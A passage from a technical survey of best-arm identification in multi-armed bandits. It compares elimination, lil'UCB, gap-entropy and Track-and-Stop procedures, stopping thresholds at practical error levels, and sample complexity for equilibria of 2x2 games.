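Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, came within a doubly logarithmic factor of the lower bound. Their procedure, exponential-gap elimination, works in stages. Stage r estimates the surviving arms to an accuracy proportional to 2⁻ʳ and gets a share of δ that shrinks like a power of 1/r, so each surviving arm needs about 4ʳ log(r/δ) samples. An arm with gap Δᵢ survives until roughly stage log₂(1/Δᵢ). The last of these stages accounts for most of its samples, and the total is of order

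$$\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1{\Delta_i^2}\ln\frac{\ln\Delta_i^{-2}}{\delta}.$$

The ln K disappears because of how each stage picks its reference arm, the one it compares the others with. Jamieson and Nowak explain that the arm with the highest sample mean makes a poor reference. The highest of many noisy means tends to be an overestimate, so comparing against it can eliminate the best arm. Guarding against this error introduces the ln K. Exponential-gap elimination instead finds a reference by median elimination, a subroutine by Even-Dar and colleagues. Median elimination samples all the arms, discards the half with the lower sample means, and repeats with higher accuracy until one arm is left. A nearly best arm only has to rank in the upper half each time, rather than first. The subroutine finds an arm within ε of the best using on the order of (K/ε²) log(1/δ) samples.

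The constant in that expression is very large. For K = 1,024 and δ = 0.1, median elimination takes about 2,600/ε² samples per arm. The naive method, which samples every arm (4/ε²) ln(2K/δ) times and picks the one with the highest mean, takes about 40/ε². Median elimination would need fewer samples than the naive method only with more than 10⁶⁰⁰ arms.

### lil'UCB

Jamieson and colleagues reached the same rate without stages or a reference arm. Their procedure, lil'UCB, samples one arm at a time, always the one with the highest index

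$$\hat\mu_i+(1+\beta)\,U(T_i),\qquad U(T)=(1+\sqrt\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2T}\ln\frac{\ln((1+\varepsilon)T)}{\omega}},$$

where Tᵢ is the number of samples from arm i so far. U is the radius from their finite iterated-logarithm bound, and β > 0 widens it. The stopping rule looks only at sample counts. With β = 1, lil'UCB stops once one arm has about nine times as many samples as all the others together, and it names that arm.

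While the best arm's interval is valid, its index stays above μ₁. The procedure therefore samples an inferior arm only while that arm's index is also above μ₁, which limits its count to order Δᵢ⁻² ln(ln(Δᵢ⁻²)/ω). The best arm gets the remaining samples and eventually has more than the rest. An inferior arm can't do the same, because it is sampled only when its index exceeds the best arm's. If both intervals are valid, this keeps its count below roughly ((2+β)/β)² times the best arm's, which is where the nine comes from.

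Most other procedures need all K intervals to be valid at once, each with error δ/K. lil'UCB does not, for two reasons. First, if an inferior arm's interval fails, the procedure samples that arm a little longer than it should. The number of extra samples has a mean of order 1/Δᵢ² and is independent across arms, so the total is of order H rather than H log K. Second, to wrongly return the i-th best arm, the procedure would have to sample it more than the i − 1 better arms combined, which gets harder as i grows. The proof therefore needs that arm's interval only at error level ωⁱ⁻¹, and these levels form a geometric series whose sum is bounded for any K.

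The theorem avoids a union bound over arms, but it requires a very small ω. It bounds the failure probability by 4√(cω) + 4cω, where c is about 21,000 for the recommended ε of 0.01, so ω has to be about 7 × 10⁻⁹ for an overall error of 5%. A plain union bound over arms, using the same radius, gives a smaller logarithm when there are at most about 200 arms.

### Ten arms

Suppose δ = 0.05 and one of ten arms is the best, one has a gap of 0.1, three have a gap of 0.2 and five have a gap of 0.5. Then H = 100 + 75 + 20 = 195. The third column below evaluates each rate with every constant set to 1. The last column gives the upper bound on total samples from each procedure's own analysis, which holds in expectation for LUCB and with probability 95% for the others.

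| Procedure | Logarithm multiplying 1/Δᵢ² | Rate alone | Guarantee with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | ln(1/δ) | 584 | |
| Successive elimination, list of means known | ln(K/δ) | 1,033 | 14,100 |
| Successive elimination | ln(KΔᵢ⁻²/δ) | 1,763 | 127,000 |
| LUCB | ln(H/δ) | 1,612 | 748,000 |
| Elimination with the radius U | ln(K ln(Δᵢ⁻²)/δ) | 1,280 | 52,000 |
| lil'UCB | ln(ln(Δᵢ⁻²)/δ) | 831 | 1,100,000 |

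The rate for lil'UCB is 2.1 times smaller than for successive elimination, but its guaranteed sample bound is nearly nine times larger. Its stopping rule, under which 90% of all samples go to the best arm, contributes a factor of ten to that bound. Exponential-gap elimination has the same rate as lil'UCB, but a single call to median elimination on two arms, with an accuracy of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, takes about 61,000 samples.

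Some of these guarantees are very loose. If the sample means stay close to the true means, successive elimination stops after about 28,000 samples, and lil'UCB with its own stopping rule stops after about 70,000. lil'UCB still needs more samples, even though it has the better rate.

For a problem of this size, changing the confidence sequence helps more than changing the search. Successive elimination with a normal mixture for each arm, tuned with ρ = 500, is guaranteed to stop within 18,200 samples. That is 28% more than an experimenter who knew the list of means would need.

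### What the simulations found

Jamieson and colleagues compared the procedures on normal rewards with variance 1/4, a permitted error of 10%, and between 10 and 10,000 arms. In the first family of problems, one arm has mean 1/2 and all others have mean 0. In the other two, the means fall from 1 as 1 − (i/K)^0.3 or 1 − (i/K)^0.6. The last family is the hardest, and with 10,000 arms its second-best mean is only 0.004 below the best. They measured stopping times over 50 runs per setting and, over 5,000 runs, how often the arm with the highest sample mean at each moment was the wrong one.

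Exponential-gap elimination stopped only slightly earlier than a non-adaptive baseline that cycles through all the arms, and their error curves were essentially the same. This poor result is unsurprising given the number of samples that median elimination prescribes, although Karnin and colleagues had reported experiments in which exponential-gap elimination outperformed the state of the art. LUCB did surprisingly well given that its rate is worse than lil'UCB's.

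The error curves showed that the procedures based on upper confidence bounds had enough data to identify the best arm with at most half as many samples as successive elimination. Successive elimination still had competitive stopping times because the other procedures' stopping rules were too conservative and kept them sampling longer than necessary.

Jamieson and colleagues therefore recommended a more aggressive setting of lil'UCB for practical use, with ε = 0, β = 1/2 and ω equal to a fifth of the permitted error. It stops when one arm has about 1 + 10/K times as many samples as all the others together. The theorem doesn't cover this setting, so there is no guarantee that it is correct. In tens of thousands of runs with a permitted error of 10%, it never returned a wrong arm. That is good evidence for problems like these three families, but simulations can't establish δ-correctness, which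 has to hold for every set of means.

In a second comparison, Jamieson and Nowak replaced the original radius in the older procedures with an iterated-logarithm one, which substantially improved both successive elimination and LUCB. The new version of LUCB was "the clear winner overall", and lil'UCB was ahead only on large problems where a single arm stands out. They conclude that removing ln K would justify using lil'UCB only if K were very large. One reason may be that LUCB tends to split its samples evenly between the top two arms, which is the sensible way to compare them, while lil'UCB takes most of its samples from the leading arm.

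### Gap entropy

Farrell's theorem shows that the iterated logarithm is unavoidable for two arms, but it doesn't imply that the logarithm must multiply every arm's 1/Δᵢ². In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, Chen and Li (2015) suspected that the comparison of the top two arms is the only obstacle, and that a quantity called the gap entropy describes the rest.

To compute it, sort the inferior arms into groups whose gaps agree to within a factor of two. Let Hᵣ be the part of H that comes from group r, and pᵣ = Hᵣ/H its share. The gap entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

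$$\operatorname{Ent}=\sum_r p_r\ln\frac1{p_r}.$$

It comes from dividing the permitted error among groups instead of among rounds or arms. If group r gets the error δᵣ, its arms need about Hᵣ ln(1/δᵣ) samples. The cheapest way to divide δ is in proportion to the shares, which gives

$$\sum_r H_r\ln\frac1{\delta p_r}=H\left(\ln\frac1\delta+\operatorname{Ent}\right).$$

When all gaps are similar in size, the entropy is zero. In the ten-arm example, the shares are 51%, 38% and 10%, so the entropy is 0.94 and the rate is 768, compared with 831 for lil'UCB.

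Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, conjectured that this expression is the right sample complexity for every set of means. Chen, Li and Qiao (2016), in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification*, came close to proving this. Their upper bound had an extra polylogarithmic factor on the term for the top two arms. Their lower bound covered only gaps that are powers of two, and only algorithms for which removing an inferior arm never increases the number of samples needed.

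*A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) and *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) independently proved the full conjecture in September 2026. For normal rewards and any δ below 0.1, the smallest possible expected number of samples, averaged over all ways of labelling the arms, is H(ln(1/δ) + Ent) up to constant factors. The averaging prevents an algorithm from gaining by happening to favour the right label. A single algorithm that isn't given the gaps achieves this rate, apart from an added term of order Δ₂⁻² log log(1/Δ₂) for the top two arms. Yao and colleagues also verified their main theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language.

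The difficult part is to show that no algorithm can do better. For each group r, Aronow and colleagues take a random arm from the group and consider the event that the algorithm finishes after sampling it roughly 4ʳ times, the number that a gap of size 2⁻ʳ calls for. They then compare all these events in one altered problem, where two arms tie for best. For groups with very different gaps, the events can't happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If αᵣ is the average number of samples per arm in group r, divided by 4ʳ, this leads to

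$$\sum_r e^{-8\alpha_r}\le1 .$$

An algorithm can therefore be fast on only a few groups. This restriction and a standard entropy inequality together imply that the algorithm needs at least H · Ent/32 samples in expectation.

The entropy is usually small. Yao and colleagues give an example in which the number of arms grows fourfold each time the gap doubles, so all groups have equal shares. With six groups, the example has 1,365 inferior arms. Its entropy is ln 6, or 1.8, whereas a union bound over the arms would add ln 1,366, or 7.2. The new algorithms establish the rate, but they are unlikely to save samples in practice. Yao and colleagues call the constants in their upper bounds large, and the budgets in Aronow and colleagues' algorithm grow by a factor of 100 with each stage.

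### Deciding whether any arm is good enough

A firm testing new advertising campaigns may only want to know whether any of them beats the current campaign, whose average return it knows. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2025) studies this problem, in which the experimenter has to name an arm whose mean is at least a known threshold μ₀ or report that there is none.

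When a good arm exists, the experimenter doesn't have to rule out the others at error level δ. Li and Cheung's algorithm alternates between exploration and confirmation phases. In exploration phase k, it searches all the arms at a loose error level of 3⁻ᵏ and picks a candidate. In the confirmation phase, it takes separate samples from the candidate alone and tests it at the required level δ. It answers "none" only when exploration has run at an error level below δ/3.

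If a good arm exists, the expected number of samples is of order

$$\frac{1}{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}\log\frac1\delta+H_{+}\log\frac{K}{\mu_1-\mu_0},$$

where H₊ adds up the inverse squares of each arm's distance from the threshold or from the best arm, whichever is larger. The permitted error now affects only one arm's term. Suppose that 1 of 1,000 arms exceeds the threshold by 0.1 and the others lie 0.1 below it. In a search for the best arm, log(1/δ) multiplies an H of about 25,000. Here it multiplies 100. The exploration still has to look at every arm, but it doesn't get longer as δ shrinks.

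If no arm is good enough, this advantage disappears, and log(1/δ) multiplies the sum over all arms. Li and Cheung prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to polylogarithmic factors. Several earlier guarantees were infinite whenever some arm's mean equaled the threshold, even if another arm was clearly above it.

### Setting the sample size in advance

Alexandra Carpentier and Andrea Locatelli showed in 2016 that on some sets of problems, a fixed budget requires more samples than a fixed confidence level does, by a factor logarithmic in the number of arms. Unlike the horizon term, this factor multiplies the whole sample size. It applies even though the final answer needs no confidence sequence when the budget is fixed at B samples. The experimenter has to divide those samples well without knowing how hard the problem is, and can't continue sampling if it turns out to be hard, as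 a fixed confidence level would allow.

Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, prove that the disadvantage of a fixed budget is at most logarithmic, even when the arms' means are related in a known way. Suppose a fixed-confidence algorithm needs A log(1/δ) samples. If the experimenter knew A, they could choose the δ at which this number equals the budget and run the algorithm once. The error probability would be at most 2δ, with at most δ from naming a wrong arm and at most δ from failing to finish.

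Since A is unknown, their method tries a range of error levels. It divides the budget into about log₂(B/K) equal parts and starts with an extremely strict level. If the algorithm doesn't finish within its part of the budget, the method moves on to a looser level, taking the square root of the error level each time. It accepts the first answer it gets. With 10 arms and 100,000 samples, this makes 13 attempts of about 7,700 samples each. The resulting bound on the error is roughly

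$$3\exp\left(-\frac{B}{4A\log_2(B/K)}\right).$$

In the example, the denominator is about 53A, compared with A if the experimenter could choose δ in advance. The reduction therefore determines the rate up to logarithmic factors, but for unstructured arms it can need far more samples than a direct fixed-budget method because of its constant.

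## Does the factor still matter when the permitted error is very small?

The horizon term adds a nearly fixed amount to the logarithm, so it becomes negligible as δ approaches zero. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, used this limit to find how many samples best-arm identification needs, including the constant factor. At the error levels experimenters usually choose, such as 0.05 or 0.01, the horizon term can still make up most of the logarithm.

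### Testing the leader against its closest rival

Most of the procedures in the previous section stop when separate confidence intervals no longer overlap. Garivier and Kaufmann test the difference between two arms directly, with a likelihood ratio. For the leading arm a and a rival b, they first find the means that make the observed rewards most probable. They then do the same under the restriction that b is at least as good as a. The evidence Z for a over b is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. For normal rewards with variance 1,

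$$Z_{a,b}(t)=\frac{N_aN_b}{N_a+N_b}\cdot\frac{(\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b)^2}{2},$$

where Nₐ is the number of samples from arm a so far. The experiment stops once the evidence against every rival, and so against the closest one, exceeds a threshold β(t, δ).

With n samples from each arm, this condition requires the sample means to differ by more than √(4β/n). If each arm instead has its own interval with the same logarithm, the intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches √(8β/n), which takes twice as many samples. They allow for both sample means being off by a full radius in opposite directions, which is much rarer than either error alone.

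Garivier and Kaufmann simulated two elimination procedures that differed only in this test, with δ = 0.1 and four arms that return 1 with probability 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4. Over 3,000 runs, the procedure with separate intervals took 9,590 samples on average and the one with likelihood ratios took 4,516. On a second problem, with five arms, using likelihood ratios reduced the average by only 8%.

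### The fewest samples that any procedure can use

The lower bound comes from comparing the true means μ, under which arm 1 is best, with some other means λ, under which another arm is best. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of all the data under μ and under λ. If μ is true, each sample from arm a adds d(μₐ, λₐ) to L on average, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the stopping time, therefore,

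$$\mathbb E_\mu[L]=\sum_a\mathbb E_\mu[N_a]\,d(\mu_a,\lambda_a).$$

A δ-correct procedure has to behave very differently under μ and λ, which is possible only if L is large on average. Kaufmann and colleagues make this precise with the event E that the procedure names arm 1. By Jensen's inequality,

$$P_\lambda(E)=\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[\mathbf 1_E\,e^{-L}\bigr]\ge P_\mu(E)\,e^{-\mathbb E_\mu[L\mid E]},$$

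so the average of L given E is at least ln(P_μ(E)/P_λ(E)). The same holds for the event that the procedure names some other arm. The procedure names arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ under μ and at most δ under λ. Averaging the two inequalities then gives

$$\sum_a\mathbb E_\mu[N_a]\,d(\mu_a,\lambda_a)\ge(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},$$

and the right-hand side approaches ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

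This must hold for every λ that makes another arm best. Garivier and Kaufmann combine all these conditions. If the procedure spends a share wₐ of its samples on arm a, the hardest λ to rule out is the one with the smallest weighted divergence, and the best shares make that smallest value as large as possible:

$$\frac1{T^*(\mu)}=\max_w\,\inf_\lambda\sum_a w_a\,d(\mu_a,\lambda_a),\qquad \mathbb E_\mu[\tau]\ge T^*(\mu)\,(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}\delta .$$

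With two normal arms of variance 1, the hardest λ moves both means to their midpoint, the best shares are equal, and T* = 8/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, T* is 800, so with δ = 0.05 every procedure needs an average of at least 2,120 samples across both arms. With more arms, T* usually has no simple formula, but for normal rewards of variance 1 it lies between 2H′ and 4H′, where H′ is the sum from the LUCB bound.

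This lower bound has no iterated logarithm. By Farrell's theorem, one is unavoidable when δ is fixed and the gap shrinks, but T* ln(1/δ) describes a fixed gap and a shrinking δ.

### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, is designed to sample the arms in the best proportions without knowing their means. In the four-arm example, those proportions are 41.7%, 39.0%, 13.6% and 5.7%. After each sample, the procedure computes the best proportions for its current estimates and samples the arm furthest behind its share. A few unlucky early rewards could make a good arm look so poor that the procedure stops sampling it and never corrects the error. To prevent this, it first samples any arm with fewer than about √t samples.

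For rewards of 0 or 1, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the threshold

$$\beta(t,\delta)=\ln\frac{2t(K-1)}{\delta}$$

makes the procedure δ-correct, however it samples the arms. The t in this formula doesn't come from a union bound over rounds. The likelihood ratio uses the best-fitting means, which the data themselves determine, so it is not a supermartingale. The proof replaces the best-fitting mean with an average over all possible means, a mixture. For n rewards from one arm, this lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most 2√n. For two arms, the factors multiply to at most 2t, so the threshold must be higher by ln(2t). The ln t is thus the price of not knowing the two means, at about ½ ln t for each.

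### Why a power of t disappears in the limit

Once the sampling shares have settled near their best values and the estimates near the true means, the evidence against the closest rival grows like t/T*. Take a threshold ln(g(t)/δ) with g(t) = Ctᵅ for some constants C and α. The experiment then stops at about the first t for which

$$\frac t{T^*}\ge\ln\frac1\delta+\alpha\ln t+\ln C .$$

The solution is of order ln(1/δ), so ln t is of order ln ln(1/δ). If we divide by ln(1/δ) and let δ go to zero, the last two terms vanish, and the stopping time divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T* for any power α. Garivier and Kaufmann's published theorem has αT* instead of T* because they solve the inequality with a general lemma that isn't tight. For 0-or-1 rewards, their threshold has α = 1, so their result matches the lower bound exactly.

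Kaufmann and colleagues prove a similar result for two equally sampled arms when g grows more slowly than any power of t, as g(t) = 1 + ln t does. Their proof uses the law of large numbers, which guarantees a last round at which the evidence per sample is more than slightly below its long-run value. After that round, only the inequality matters.

A factor in front of the whole logarithm does affect the constant. For two arms with 0-or-1 rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues could prove δ-correctness only for the threshold 2 ln(t ln²(3t)/δ). The 2 also multiplies ln(1/δ), so their guaranteed sample size is twice the optimal one even as δ approaches 0.

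### The thresholds at ordinary error levels

The table below compares thresholds for two normal arms of variance 1 that the experimenter samples equally often. The last column gives the total number of samples needed for the evidence to pass each threshold when the gap is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the sample means equal the true means.

| Threshold | δ = 0.05, t = 1,000 | δ = 0.05, t = 100,000 | δ = 0.01, t = 100,000 | δ = 10⁻¹⁰, t = 100,000 | Samples to stop |
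|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look, ln(1/δ) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 23.0 | 2,400 |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 230 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 3,100 |
| Unproved, ln((1 + ln t)/δ) | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 25.6 | 4,200 |
| Stitched | 9.3 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 36.1 | 7,700 |
| Kaufmann and Koolen | 15.4 | 16.9 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 13,000 |
| Union bound over rounds | 14.2 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 39.7 | 13,900 |

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the union-bound threshold ln(t/δ) + 2 ln ln(6t) so that the error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most δ. At δ = 0.05, this threshold makes the experiment almost six times as long as the leading term, T* ln(1/δ). The excess falls to 10% only when δ is about 10⁻⁷⁵.

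The stitched threshold, also by Kaufmann and colleagues, is

$$\ln\frac1\delta+3\ln\ln\frac1\delta+\frac32\ln\ln\frac{et}2 ,$$

and it is valid for δ up to 0.1. It cuts the union bound's sample size nearly in half. Part of what remains has nothing to do with time. The term 3 ln ln(1/δ) adds 3.3 at δ = 0.05 and 9.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Emilie Kaufmann and Wouter Koolen's 2021 paper *Mixture Martingales Revisited* covers any number of arms and any sampling rule. For normal rewards its threshold is

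$$2\,C\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{K-1}\delta\right)+4\ln\left(4+\ln\frac t2\right),$$

where C(x) is close to x + ln x for large x. The time-dependent term grows extremely slowly, but it already equals 9.3 at t = 1,000. With two arms and δ = 0.05, this threshold falls below the union bound's only after about 4,000 samples. An iterated logarithm in the formula is therefore no assurance of a shorter experiment.

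The normal mixture, with ρ counted in pairs of samples, is the lowest of the proved thresholds that allow continuous checking. It helps that the experimenter tuned it to roughly the right gap and that it bounds only the difference between the arms instead of both means. For symmetric noise, it can also use 2δ in place of δ, because when the arms are tied, half of the false stops favour each arm. It is even lower than the unproved threshold ln((1 + ln t)/δ), which many experiments use.

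That exact threshold is not δ-correct for this two-arm problem. A sharper form of the law of the iterated logarithm shows that a mean-zero sum eventually exceeds √(2t(ln ln t + c)) with probability one, however large the constant c is, so the experiment always stops if the arms are tied. The error probability therefore approaches 1/2 as the gap shrinks to zero, by the same continuity argument as in Farrell's theorem. But errors accumulate very slowly. At δ = 0.05 and t around 100,000, running a nearly tied experiment ten times as long adds only about half a percentage point to the error probability. A slightly larger coefficient on ln ln t, such as the 3/2 in the stitched threshold, removes the problem.

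### Measured error rates and stopping times

Simulations are consistent with this slow accumulation. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each two-arm experiment a million times, with normal rewards of variance 1/4 and a gap of 0.5 or 0.01. The threshold ln((1 + ln t)/δ) kept the observed error rate below δ at both gaps. With ln(1/δ), the error rate could exceed δ at the smaller gap. With ln(t/δ), experiments at the smaller gap lasted about three times as long as with the other thresholds at comparable error rates, a length Kaufmann and colleagues call "really prohibitive".

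They also compared these sequential experiments with fixed-length ones. For the same error probability, the best sequential rule usually needed about twice as many samples on average. This comparison favors the fixed-length experiment, because choosing the right length would require knowing the gap.

In Garivier and Kaufmann's four-arm problem, Track-and-Stop took 4,052 samples on average at δ = 0.1. T* is about 990 for these means, so the lower bound is about 1,740 samples, and the average was 2.3 times that. The average is consistent with the unproved threshold, which the evidence should pass at around 4,500 samples. The proved threshold ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) would require about 13,500. Garivier and Kaufmann report that even the unproved threshold seemed too conservative in their simulations. On these problems, then, the sample size depends much more on what the proofs require than on the errors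 that actually occur.

Track-and-Stop's sampling rule helps too. The elimination procedure with likelihood-ratio tests needed 11% more samples than Track-and-Stop on the first problem, but more than twice as many on the second. Elimination has to sample the last two surviving arms equally often, and in the second problem the best arm should get about a third more samples than the runner-up.

### Requiring validity only after a burn-in

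One response to overly cautious thresholds is to ask for a weaker guarantee. Cho and Kallus (2026), in *Exploration in the Limit*, add a burn-in time t₀ before which the experiment may not stop. They require only that

$$\limsup_{t_0\to\infty}P(\text{the procedure names a wrong arm})\le\delta .$$

The experimenter can still check the data at every round after t₀, and the guarantee covers all those checks together. But it holds only in the limit of long burn-ins, so it gives no upper bound on the error probability for a particular burn-in, such as 1,000 samples.

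In exchange, the experimenter needs to know much less about the rewards. An exact guarantee requires a known bound on their range or tails, and a loose bound makes the intervals wide. Cho and Kallus assume that the rewards are bounded, but their procedure doesn't use the bound. The procedure can estimate variances from the data and use information about each participant to reduce noise. These estimates have time to become accurate because early looks are excluded.

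Under mild convergence conditions, Cho and Kallus show that as δ shrinks, their procedure needs no more samples than the best possible procedure for normal rewards with known variances. In simulations with a simple set-up from earlier work, the procedure reduced the average number of samples by up to 33% while keeping the error rate within the permitted level.

That saving is small compared with the differences in the table, where choosing a better exactly valid threshold cuts the sample size by more than half. The relaxation should help more when the noise is much smaller than the known range suggests, as with an arm that succeeds once in every hundred tries. It also suits experiments that must run for a long time anyway. An exact guarantee is better for a short experiment in which a wrong answer would do serious harm, because the relaxed guarantee holds only in the limit.

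### Cheap scores and selective audits

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies best-arm identification to the design of customer-support systems, using texts such as chat transcripts as evidence. Each arm is a way of configuring the system. A language model scores every transcript for about one cent each, and a human reviewer can audit one for about 20 cents. The best arm is the one with the highest average human score.

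The automated scores can be biased, by different amounts for different configurations, so no number of them can identify the best arm without audits. Averaging only the audited cases doesn't work either, since the procedure may choose to audit unusual ones. Ao and colleagues correct for both problems by recording the probability π with which the procedure audits each case. Let F be the automated score, Y the human score, and A equal to 1 if an audit takes place and 0 otherwise. They average

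$$F+\frac{A}{\pi}(Y-F),$$

whose expected value is the arm's true mean, whatever rule sets π, as long as π never falls below a fixed minimum p. Stitched bounds for the automated scores and for the corrections then give a confidence sequence for each arm, and the experiment stops when the leader's interval lies above all the others.

In a simulation with four arms, means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the intervals contained all the true means in each of 1,000 runs. But no run had stopped by round 2,000, when the intervals were still 11 units wide on average for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. With these bounds, separating the top two arms would take nearly 20 million evaluations of each.

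The horizon term is only a small part of the reason, although it makes up a little more than half of the logarithm at that sample size. Dividing by π can multiply a correction by up to 20, and the bounds are set as if corrections this large were typical. They therefore allow for a variance of 400 per evaluation, while the actual variance for the top two arms is about 1.5. This difference alone multiplies the required sample size by about 260, so a bound that adapts to the observed variance would help far more here than a better treatment of time.

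The savings that Ao and colleagues report come from other stopping rules. In one experiment, four configurations classified 385 banking queries, and one human label could check all four answers to a query. The configurations agreed on 338 queries, so labels for those could not affect the comparison. Finding a configuration within one percentage point of the best took 222 labels on average when sampling from all the queries, and 28 when sampling only from those where the configurations disagreed.

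Another experiment used likelihood-ratio stopping with a list of three fully specified models, one of which was true. This rule doesn't estimate any means, and the likelihood ratio between two fixed models is a martingale, so the threshold is ln(2/δ), which does not depend on t. Over 1,000 runs at each level, the error rate was 6.7% for δ = 0.1, 5.1% for δ = 0.05 and 1.0% for δ = 0.01. The error rate is clearly below δ at 0.1, but matches it within sampling error at 0.05 and 0.01, so at those two levels there is little room to lower the threshold without exceeding the permitted error.

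Even without a horizon term, the small-δ limit predicted the actual cost poorly. The procedure that is optimal in the limit cost 34% more than the leading term predicts at δ = 0.01, and 19% more at δ = 10⁻⁹, because it first has to identify the true model. At δ = 0.05, a simpler procedure that runs all three configurations every time cost 6% less. The low threshold also depends on the true model being on the list. When Ao and colleagues shifted some of the success probabilities by 0.025, leaving every arm's mean unchanged, the likelihood-ratio rule selected a wrong arm in 433 of 1,000 runs.

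## How does the factor enter the search for an equilibrium of a 2×2 game?

In a 2×2 game there are four unknown means, and the answer is usually a pair of probabilities that depends on all of them. Maiti and colleagues determined how many samples the players need, up to constants and logarithms. Their upper bound contains a log(T/δ) only where the players stop early. Write the table of payoffs as

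$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the players sample all four entries once per round. Sample sizes below are per entry, so the total is four times as large.

### Estimating the whole table first

The simplest method fixes the number of samples n in advance, estimates every entry, and returns an equilibrium of the estimated table Â. It works because small errors in the entries can create only small incentives to deviate. Suppose that every entry of Â is within η of the true one, and that (x, y) is an equilibrium of Â. An expected payoff is an average of entries, so it also changes by at most η when Â replaces A. For any other strategy x′ of the row player,

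$$x'^{\top}Ay\;\le\;x'^{\top}\hat Ay+\eta\;\le\;x^{\top}\hat Ay+\eta\;\le\;x^{\top}Ay+2\eta .$$

The middle step holds because x is a best response to y in the estimated game. The same argument applies to the column player, so (x, y) is a 2η-Nash equilibrium of the true game. With η = ε/2, it is an ε-Nash equilibrium and therefore an ε-good solution.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) states this lemma for any number of players. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) adds a converse, that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2η-Nash equilibrium of the estimated one.

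By Hoeffding's bound and a union bound over the four entries, the required accuracy has probability at least 1 − δ when

$$n=\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac8\delta .$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 406,000 samples. The count has no horizon term because the players look at the data only once, at a time they chose beforehand. But they need this many samples in every game, including the bidding game, whose pure equilibrium would be obvious after far fewer.

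### Why the value is easier to get right than the strategies

Let p be the probability that the row player picks row 1 and q the probability that the column player picks column 1. If the only equilibrium is mixed, its probabilities are

$$p^*=\frac{d-c}{D},\qquad q^*=\frac{d-b}{D},\qquad D=a-b-c+d .$$

Multiplying out the expected payoff gives an exact formula, in which V* is the value of the game:

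$$V(p,q)=V^*+D\,(p-p^*)(q-q^*).$$

The error in the value is thus D times the product of the errors in p and q. If p and q are each off by 0.01 in the matching game, where D = 2, the expected payoff is off by only 0.0002.

An estimate of p* has an error of at most 2r/|D̂| when every entry is within r of its true value, where D̂ is the estimate of D. The same bound holds for q*. The error in the value is therefore at most

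$$\frac{4\,|D|\,r^2}{\hat D^2}\approx\frac{4r^2}{|D|} .$$

Since r² shrinks like 1/n, an ε-good solution needs on the order of 1/(ε|D|) samples, whereas the simple method uses 1/ε². A player's gain from deviating shrinks more slowly, like r, because it depends only on the other player's error.

In the matching game, the two targets require very different numbers of samples. With normal noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.01, the equilibrium of the estimated table is ε-good with probability 95% after about 110 samples, but it is an ε-Nash equilibrium with the same probability only after about 12,500. These figures come from the normal distribution of the errors in this particular game, so players who don't know the game can't use them to decide when to stop.

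The remaining difficulty is to find out whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed. That depends on the signs of four differences between neighbouring entries, and the smallest of these differences is

$$\Delta_{\min}=\min\{|a-b|,\,|a-c|,\,|d-b|,\,|d-c|\}.$$

In a game with a mixed equilibrium, |D| is the sum of two of the gaps, so it is at least 2Δmin. Δmin is 1 in the matching game and 2/3 in the bidding game.

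### An algorithm that stops early when the game allows it

For ε-good solutions, Maiti and colleagues begin with a longest possible run of

$$T=\frac8{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{16}\delta$$

rounds. At every round t up to T, the algorithm computes the radius

$$r_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(16T/\delta)}{t}}$$

and tests whether the estimated Δmin is at least ten times as large. A difference between two entries can be off by two radii, so once the test succeeds, each true gap is within 20% of its estimate. All the signs are then right, and D is also known to within 20% if the equilibrium is mixed.

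If the estimated game has a pure equilibrium, the true game has the same one and the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it takes

$$N=\frac{80}{\varepsilon|\tilde D|}\ln\frac{16T}\delta$$

further samples of each entry, where D̃ is the estimate of D from the testing phase, and returns the equilibrium of the refined estimates. If the test never succeeds, or N is as large as T, the algorithm falls back on the simple method and uses the estimates after T rounds.

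The answer is correct if two events both hold, and each fails with probability at most δ/2. The first is that all four estimates lie within rₜ of the true entries at every round t up to T. A union bound over four entries, two directions and T rounds gives a failure probability of at most 8T · δ/(16T) = δ/2. The second is that the estimates after exactly T rounds are within ε/2 of the true entries. This event concerns a single round, so its failure probability is at most 8 · δ/16 = δ/2 with no T in the logarithm.

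### Two logarithms in the same upper bound

The number of samples is, up to a constant, the smaller of

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max\left\{\frac1{\Delta_{\min}^2},\frac1{\varepsilon|D|}\right\}\log\frac1{\varepsilon\delta} .$$

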